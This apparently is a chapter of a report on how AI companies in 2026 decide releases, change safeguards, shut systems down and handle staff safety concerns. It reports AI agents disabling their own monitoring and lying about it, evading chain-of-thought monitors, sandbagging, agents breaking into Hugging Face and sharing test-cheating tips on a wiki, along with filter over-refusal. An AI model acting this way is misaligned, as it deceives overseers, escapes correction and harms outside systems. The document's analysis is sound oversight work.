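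By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test that involved writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that the model could break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath.

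OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model acting without authorisation. In tests where attackers tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and account checks to stop the requests Astra didn't refuse. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and placed decoy targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, but Astra never did.

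OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The Daybreak Blue access programme would later extend this to more defenders. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt other customers' legitimate work, and warned them about it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic was promising its customers fewer interruptions at the time.

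On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed a remaining risk that the model could evade monitoring. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. It could underperform on an evaluation undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

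That is fair, but the ability still makes other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitors may have missed more. In the invented example, if dangerous models hid their abilities so well that the test caught only 40% of them, about 14% of cleared models would be dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

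OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September describe the evidence and safeguards well, but none names the person who accepted the remaining risk. They also don't say whether the Safety and Security Committee, which had the power to halt the release, examined it.

### What outside testers found

Outside tests supported OpenAI's judgement of Astra's abilities. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, compared Astra with Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, testing how well they found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% on hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

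The evidence about Astra's behaviour was more mixed. On 28 September, less than four weeks after the release, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The finding weakens the general assurance that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, though it doesn't contradict OpenAI's decoy results, because a model can leave one kind of target alone and attack another. A release decision should specify beforehand whether a finding like this reopens it.

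On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest test network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started without login details and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while Sol succeeded in none. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The models had to form hypotheses, test them, and build or repair their own tools.

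Between the two versions, the time and cost of a median run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

These results closely match the second condition for a Critical rating, but real companies may be harder to attack. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models might have been more effective with more computing power or a human guide.

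AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so its results show what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights, not what an ordinary customer could do. If OpenAI had tied its original decision to the cost of a successful attack, a fall of more than half in that cost would be a good reason to reconsider it.

### "Others have released the same"

Less than a month after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest set of hacking exercises (71.4% to 68.6%), according to Digital Today. A company can use such figures in a marginal risk analysis to argue that withholding its own model protects nobody and only keeps defenders from using it.

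The argument is sometimes correct, for example when an equally capable model is already free to download. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But AISI cautioned that this did not show that open models would soon match the larger jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The argument has a serious flaw when several companies use it. Suppose Marlpit's model would lead to 10 successful attacks on hospitals a month if it were the only one available, and so would a rival's. With both available there would be 12, because most attackers need only one model. Marlpit can truthfully say that its model adds only two attacks to the 10 that the rival's would cause alone, and the rival can say the same about Marlpit's. Together they account for four of the 12 attacks, and neither company counts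 the other eight.

The argument that withholding a model is pointless because rivals will catch up is weaker still when those rivals have not yet released anything. If Marlpit expects a rival to catch up in six months and releases now, it causes 60 attacks that would not have happened in that time. Defenders also lose six months to repair their systems. Graham's estimate of six to 18 months was therefore a reason to start repairs quickly, and it did not show that withholding the model was pointless.

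Comparing each model only with what is already on sale also lets the total risk rise gradually. If each of ten releases increases attacks by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but attacks end up at 2.6 times their original number. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they judged each new case of seal damage against the damage they had already accepted.

A rival's hosted model is also a weak reason to release downloadable weights. The rival can still improve its filters or withdraw its model, which would reduce the risk that Marlpit thought was there anyway, but Marlpit's weights would remain available. Equal test scores don't mean that customers can get equally dangerous help from both models, because one company may have much better safeguards than the other. A decision record that relies on a rival's model should therefore name the model, show that people can actually misuse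 it in the same way, and require a new decision if the rival restricts it.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold and struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

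Their worries were partly technical. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false version of it for their monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, but others did not, and several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and the story doesn't show how many of them agree.

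Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and lets the company change its mind later. The company could still share some of what the model produces. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check and use a proof without access to the model. Sharing only output works less well for an agent that has to operate inside a customer's systems.

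Anthropic was right when it answered Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal use. A developer can also use a withheld model to speed up its research, as Anthropic did with Model 2, while outsiders have less chance to find the model's faults. If the strongest models all stayed internal, a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could use or examine. Internal deployment therefore needs its own evidence, sign-off and conditions. OpenAI moved in this direction with Astra by requiring models of that class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them.

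Six days after Mills's story appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause is likely to reduce Anthropic's sales, which makes it a more convincing sign of restraint than withholding a model it had never planned to sell. But it addresses what customers might do with a new model, which by Anthropic's own argument is only part of the danger. Anthropic can still use such models itself, though a separate rule makes it wait 14 days before applying them to research on more capable ones.

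The hold will also need a clear condition for ending. Filters can always improve, so if the condition is only a "better" filter, Marlpit could count almost any improvement as enough once a competitor launches something new. It could instead commit to resuming releases only when the filter stops 99% of the attacks in a test run by outsiders, using attacks its engineers have not seen. At 2,000 dangerous attempts a month, 20 would still get through, and the chief executive would have to accept responsibility for those 20 in writing before release.

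## Changing safeguards or shutting off a system already in use

A company that hosts its model can change the filter, the model's instructions or the access rules within hours, and many customers will never notice. The full release procedure is far too slow for a change needed when attackers are already exploiting a hole in the filter. But if every change can skip the procedure, an engineer under pressure from an angry customer can quickly remove the protections that justified the release.

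A company can avoid both problems by making safeguards easier to tighten than to loosen. One person on duty should be able to tighten a safeguard immediately, while loosening one should require evidence, someone to challenge the change, and a second signature.

### Why tightening can be quicker than loosening

Suppose Marlpit's engineer on duty reads a forum post describing a new way around the misuse filter. If the trick works, the filter will stop 90% of the 2,000 dangerous attempts a month instead of 97%. That lets through 140 more a month, or about nine in two days. She can restore the 97% rate by making the filter stricter, but it will then wrongly block 10% of the 100,000 legitimate chemistry requests Marlpit receives each month, up from 2%. That adds about 530 needless refusals in two days.

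She thinks the post has only a 10% chance of being right. Waiting two days for proof would let through about 0.9 extra dangerous answers on average. Tightening immediately is better if one dangerous answer does more harm than about 570 needless refusals, which is very likely if the answer helps someone build a weapon. The chemists can also ask again later in the week, but nobody can take back instructions that an attacker has saved.

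Loosening a safeguard by mistake is harder to repair than tightening one by mistake, and the company is under more pressure to loosen. Customers complain every day about blocked requests, but people protected by a filter don't know it, so they never write in.

Tightening safeguards can still hurt people who need an answer urgently, such as a doctor treating a poisoning or a security team under attack. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that in 2026 several security researchers, all outside the United States and Europe, suddenly lost access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. OpenAI called it a technical error and told them to verify their identities again.

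Marlpit's engineer should therefore record her reason and tell the affected users, and someone else should review the change within, say, three days. If that review is missed, it is safer to leave the emergency restriction in place and refer the missed review to the chief executive. A restriction that expired unless someone renewed it could leave a safeguard looser just because a reviewer was on holiday.

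Loosening a safeguard takes more steps:

1. The person who wants the change writes down what it will newly allow, and for whom.
2. Testers measure how many legitimate requests it frees and how many dangerous ones it lets through, using attacks that the filter's builders haven't seen.
3. A challenger whose pay doesn't depend on sales makes the case against it.
4. Two people sign, at least one of them from outside the product team.
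5. Engineers try the change on a small share of users, having agreed beforehand which results would make them reverse it.

Some changes are hard to classify. Deleting customers' data sooner protects their privacy, for example, but leaves less evidence of misuse. If the head of safety or the challenger thinks a change could increase serious harm, Marlpit should treat it as a loosening.

### Shutting a system down and restarting it

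An emergency shutdown is an extreme form of tightening, so the engineer on duty should be able to order one alone. If the system is an agent, she first cuts off its network access and cancels its passwords, because it could take hundreds of actions while she looks for every running copy. She then stops the copies, saves the logs, and alerts the head of safety and anyone outside the company whose systems the agent may have accessed.

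If she can't quickly tell whether an alarm is real, she should stop the system, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts requires.

A company can't shut off a model that hospitals use every day unless it has an earlier version ready to take over. But older versions have faults too. Anthropic's usage rules forbid sexually explicit content, yet Scott reports that its older model Opus 4.6 produced such content in ten out of ten direct requests. Customers were still sending that model about 1.17 million requests on one day in August 2026. The researcher who reported the problem received only automated replies, so it is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic had decided to leave the model unchanged.

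Restarting a system that has been shut off is a way of loosening safeguards. Before the restart, staff should have found the cause of the problem and tested the fix, and two people should sign off. The engineer who ordered the halt should give her view, but the decision shouldn't depend on her alone. If it did, she would face the complaints about every hour of lost revenue, and she might hesitate to order a halt the next time.

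### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes in training. One of them rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

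Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It did not name the person who made the decision. In practice the testers were advisers, since the update went out despite their misgivings.

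OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI was sensible to use a quick partial remedy before the slower complete one.

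OpenAI then said it would treat issues such as deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even if measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

These are real improvements, but OpenAI did not say whose misgivings would be enough to stop a launch. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off still can't tell from the new rules whether she can do that or only start a discussion. The case also shows why a company needs to apply its rule for loosening safeguards to more than the things it calls safeguards. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't proactively announced it, but the new training weakened a protection even though nobody had proposed doing so.

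### How Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it deliberately made the safeguards too strict. It acknowledged in its launch post that they were "stricter than would be ideal" and promised to refine them. A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests, sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead of letting Fable 5 answer them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Starting strict and loosening later is a reasonable way to release a model early, provided that each loosening gets proper scrutiny.

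The first change came within two days and concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. If someone asked Fable 5 for help developing frontier language models, it could give less effective help without telling them. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might not have comparable safeguards. It had disclosed the measure in the model's system card, and many people objected.

On 11 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, sending flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user each time. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

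Secrecy can make a filter harder to beat, but it also stops users from objecting. People could complain about this safeguard only because Anthropic had described it in the system card. Otherwise, a researcher who got a poor answer would probably have blamed the model. A company can keep the details of a filter secret and still tell users when the filter affects an answer.

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. Staff rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier and checked the result. In tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. For harmful and dual-use research, Anthropic said only that it would still "generally trigger". Dual-use research could help either a drug developer or a weapon maker, and Anthropic kept blocking it in fields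 such as virology and toxicology.

The largest set of changes came on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was partly because the filter was more precise and partly because Anthropic now allowed customers to use Fable to find flaws in software, though not to write attacks that exploit them.

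These two causes need different evidence. Testers can measure whether a filter has become more precise. Deciding whether to let the public search for software flaws requires a judgement about whether attackers or the people repairing the software will benefit more. Anthropic's evidence included its own attack tests, tests by two outside organisations, and automated testing by the security company Gray Swan. None of these tests found a way around the safeguards that Anthropic considered critical. This suggests the filter still blocks what Anthropic intends it to block, but it can't show that the new permission was wise.

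Customers had pushed for these changes. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios noted that the new models addressed the main criticisms of the first release. But Anthropic had said in June that it would start with conservative safeguards and improve them over time, so commercial pressure may not have been the only reason for the changes.

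A change to data storage is harder to defend. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, because a skilled attacker may spread a job over many sessions and accounts. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, said this made the model difficult to use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that the company worked on with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read it.

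The replacement safeguard wasn't ready in September. Anthropic planned to phase it in from the autumn, and until then it let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention. Yet Anthropic says that checking each exchange separately and then discarding the data is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. By its own reasoning, it removed a safeguard before the substitute was available. The risk may be small, since large, established businesses are unlikely to be attackers themselves, but Anthropic also reports that criminals have stolen such customers' login details. Under the loosening rule, Marlpit would have kept the old safeguard until the new one worked, or had two people sign for the period without either.

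In its announcements, Anthropic doesn't name the person who approved any of these changes, or anyone whose job was to argue against them. It lists mostly customers and cloud providers as having helped design the new data system, though a hospital that might be attacked through a stolen account had just as much at stake.

### The Defense Department's demand

Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to lift limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

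Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a possible danger to the government's own systems. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's worries, but critics object that its agreement gives the military wide latitude and could allow surveillance of American citizens. Axios also reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's app download charts in the following days. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have won it some customers.

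The dispute was mostly about who should decide, and test results could have settled only part of it. There is a serious argument for the department. A company that sells trucks to an army doesn't normally decide where the army drives them. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither chose Anthropic's managers to set military policy.

This argument is stronger for some restrictions than for others. Whether a model is reliable enough to select targets without a person is partly a technical question, and its developer may know the answer better than a general does. Domestic surveillance is mainly a question about citizens' rights, on which Anthropic has no special expertise. But the department was a poor judge of that question too, because it wanted the capability and could punish the supplier for refusing. Under the loosening rule, a court, a legislative committee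 or someone else independent of both sides would have examined the request before either side acted.

The case also shows that a company's internal rules, such as a requirement for two signatures, do not protect anyone from a use that another developer permits. Anthropic could refuse to loosen its own restrictions, but its refusal did not bind OpenAI.

### A change that nobody decided

In each of these cases, people decided whether to change a safeguard. In October 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents doing internal coding jobs had weakened the systems that monitored them, although nobody had asked them to. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them then falsely told its user that it had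 left the monitoring in place.

OpenAI dated the first case to 3 October, discovered the second on 6 October, and disclosed both on 20 October. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The agents made these changes without proposing them first, and the changes took effect immediately, so no one could object beforehand.

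OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The agents may have been too eager to finish their tasks, or they may have had a tendency to avoid monitoring. The difference matters for training future models because clearer instructions might help an overeager agent but would do little to stop one that tends to avoid monitoring.

A company can protect the monitoring without knowing which explanation is right. It can deny every agent the permissions needed to alter its own monitor, and refuse to run software whose monitor is off. It can also treat it as an alarm when a monitor stops reporting. To check whether a monitor is running, the company should look at the system itself instead of asking the agent. OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests for whether models tend to evade it.

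A written rule requiring two signatures to loosen a safeguard does nothing if the software lets an agent loosen it without any. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the agents had no decision right over the monitoring, but they could in practice change it. Marlpit should compare its map of powers with the actual permissions on its computers, and do so again whenever it gives an agent a new tool.

### What companies publish about containing a rogue model

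If an agent keeps acting against its developer's wishes, the developer needs to know what to cut off first and when to shut the model down completely. Guidelight AI Standards, an outside group, graded five developers in 2026 on the plans they had published for this. OpenAI scored highest with three out of five, mostly because it had paused some work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had any plan.

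Scott, who reported the grades, quotes Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, as saying that a developer without a plan would be "winging it in response to this much faster adversary". Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI. The grades cover only published plans, so a company with a low score could have a good plan that it keeps private. The grades may also be out of date. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards with a section on incident response and disclosure.

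Companies have a legal reason to avoid specific safety promises. A lawyer told TechCrunch that if a company makes a very specific promise and fails to keep it, it could face a claim of deceptive marketing. This may help explain why Stelling and colleagues found so much discretionary wording in safety frameworks, even for steps as serious as a pause. The concern is reasonable, especially for promises about results. If Marlpit promises to stop any rogue agent within ten minutes and takes 40, its critics have grounds to sue.

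But Marlpit could publish a useful plan without promising a result. It could say that the engineer on duty may halt any agent without asking permission and that a restart needs two signatures, because it controls whether it follows both rules. It could also report that its last practice shutdown took 40 minutes. Reporting a past result doesn't commit Marlpit to repeating it, and customers and potential victims would learn more from it than from a pledge to respond "as appropriate". Some details should stay private, such as the exact controls an agent would need to defeat. The name of the person who can order a shutdown would help an agent or an attacker much less, though the company may prefer to give it to a regulator rather than publish it.

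## Raising a safety concern and getting an answer

Marlpit's engineer on duty can halt an agent on her own authority, but most people who notice something wrong at an AI company have to persuade someone who has that authority. Their chances of success depend on whom they tell, whether that person has to reply, and how raising an unwelcome concern affects their career.

### Six places to take a concern

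Suppose that three weeks before a new model's release, a tester at Marlpit's California office suspects that the model is deliberately doing badly on biology tests. If she is right, it has crossed the capability threshold without anyone noticing.

| Whom she tells | What she may disclose | Protection under California's SB 53 | Who must reply, and when | How the concern can die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
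| Her manager | Everything relevant | Yes, for serious enough concerns | Nobody | He thinks it is minor and tells no one |
| The anonymous internal channel | Everything relevant, though the details may identify her | Yes, on the same terms | The company, every month | The investigation is still open at launch |
| The head of safety | Everything relevant | Yes, if he can investigate or fix the problem | Nobody | He approved the tests himself |
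| A board member | Everything relevant | Unclear if she writes directly | Nobody; the board sees channel reports every quarter | The launch comes before the next quarterly report |
| The attorney general or a federal agency | Evidence of the danger or the breach | Yes, on the same terms | Nobody | The office has no one who understands the test |
| A journalist | Whatever her confidentiality agreement allows | None | Nobody | The company denies it and the journalist can't check |

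Only the internal channel guarantees her a reply, but the reply may come too late. If the first monthly update takes 30 days, it will arrive nine days after the launch. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, and Marlpit can release the model before it ends. Anonymity also doesn't help much if only four people ran the test.

Marlpit could fix the timing by adopting its own rule that nobody signs off on a release until every concern about it has a written answer.

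Taking a concern to the board has its own risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company reprimanded him for sharing a memo about weak security with board members, and later cited the memo when it fired him in 2024. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz discussed Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*.

### What the law protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or using contracts to prevent such reports. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If Marlpit fires the tester and she shows that her report contributed to the firing, Marlpit must prove by clear and convincing evidence that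 it would have fired her anyway.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies, but a network engineer who stumbles on an agent's traffic may not, and a contractor doesn't. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The act also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

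The tester may do better to argue that Marlpit is violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If Marlpit is about to skip a protection that its framework requires, she doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely. But this argument works only if the framework contains a commitment specific enough to violate. The "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in so many frameworks therefore leaves employees with less protection too.

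Employees outside the act's definition can rely on an older California law, which protects anyone who tells a supervisor or the government about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It is less useful for reporting a danger that no law forbids.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader in some respects. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. A company with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and tell the person within three months what it has done. Regulators also have three months, or six in justified cases. The directive can protect someone who goes public, for example if she reported the problem first and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she has good reason to think the danger is imminent. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act.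 But the report must concern a breach of law, and an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on the directive.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with a companion bill planned in the House, according to MeriTalk. The bill would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups in favour, but the bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026.

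In October 2026 three House members introduced a wider bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Federal law also bars companies listed on a stock exchange from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. This could protect an employee who reports a serious lie about a model's safety in a document for investors, but it would not cover a report about a terrible risk that the company had honestly disclosed.

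### How the warnings at OpenAI got lost

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. Readers can trace who knew what from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not lead to an effective response |
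| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The leaders of the response still didn't understand what the agents' messages meant | Staff resumed the tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
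| 19 July | A new alert led to an investigation | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and informed the public a day later |

Rosenbacke and colleagues refer to a July audit, while OpenAI's own account describes the 19 July alert and the investigation that followed. The alert came 54 days after the first sighting.

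Responders found the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders handling the outage still did not know it existed. They treated the problem as a software vulnerability and patched it, which was sensible given what they knew. If they had known that agents were sharing ways around the restrictions, they would have had a strong reason not to restart the tests two days later.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI still did not realise that the agents were its own, and contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI had been affected, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

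Acting in May might not have prevented the break-in, since the July agents found new ways out after OpenAI had closed the old ones. But the model mainly responsible had trained while the message board and internet access were available, so stopping earlier might have kept it from picking up the habit. OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about its own fault. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have.

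OpenAI has since put much of its effort into automated monitoring. It calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert then would have been useful, but the internal team had noticed related behaviour without such a system more than six weeks before the breach.

The company also promised a protocol for misaligned behaviour that will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run or approve its restart. These are the right gaps to fill, since the agents' behaviour had fallen between the responsibilities of the safety and security teams. But none of the protocol's four parts requires anyone to reply to the person who raised the concern. If the team that saw the traffic in May had been owed a written answer within a week, someone would have had to find out what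 the agents were doing or say in early June that nobody had checked.

### When the concern reaches the press

For about two months, OpenAI's agents had also used an almost abandoned German wiki as a message board, where they shared tips for cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which leaves open whether executives had.

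Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether there were other cases like the Hugging Face one. According to one of them, the company refused to answer. No American law required it to disclose such an incident. The AI Act, however, requires providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when.

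The American public got an answer through a leak, after a congressional letter had failed to get one. The people who leaked took a considerable risk, since SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. The staff who later told reporters about their doubts over unreleased models took the same risk.

The press is also a poor substitute for a working channel to raise safety concerns. A journalist can't stop a test or inspect a company's logs, and usually hears about a danger after the event. Regulators have stronger tools, such as subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general had served one on OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident by late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

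### Why people who notice say nothing

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% of them had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common fears were being seen as troublemakers and damaging relationships they valued. Many also thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small and came from ordinary workplaces, but these reasons for silence plausibly apply at an AI company, where colleagues may be close friends and a launch may be worth a lot of money to all of them.

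People also stay silent because others do. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored the smoke. An engineer who sees strange traffic that doesn't seem to worry her teammates is in much the same position, even if her employer would never punish her for speaking up.

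Legal protection can reduce the fear of dismissal, but it does not help someone who stays silent because they assume the security team already knows. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that staff must escalate could help more in that case, because the engineer would no longer have to decide whether the traffic is strange enough to mention.

Employees can have reason to fear retaliation even when nobody can prove it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that everyone still at the company can take a warning from how hard it is to prove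 why she was fired. They are campaigning for stronger protection, but their point holds even if OpenAI's explanation is true, because her colleagues cannot check it.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened to take away their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. The company backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

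Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, pointed out that under these terms OpenAI could have fired a Safety Advisory Group member who disagreed with the leadership, then used their shares to stop them from telling the public or the government why.

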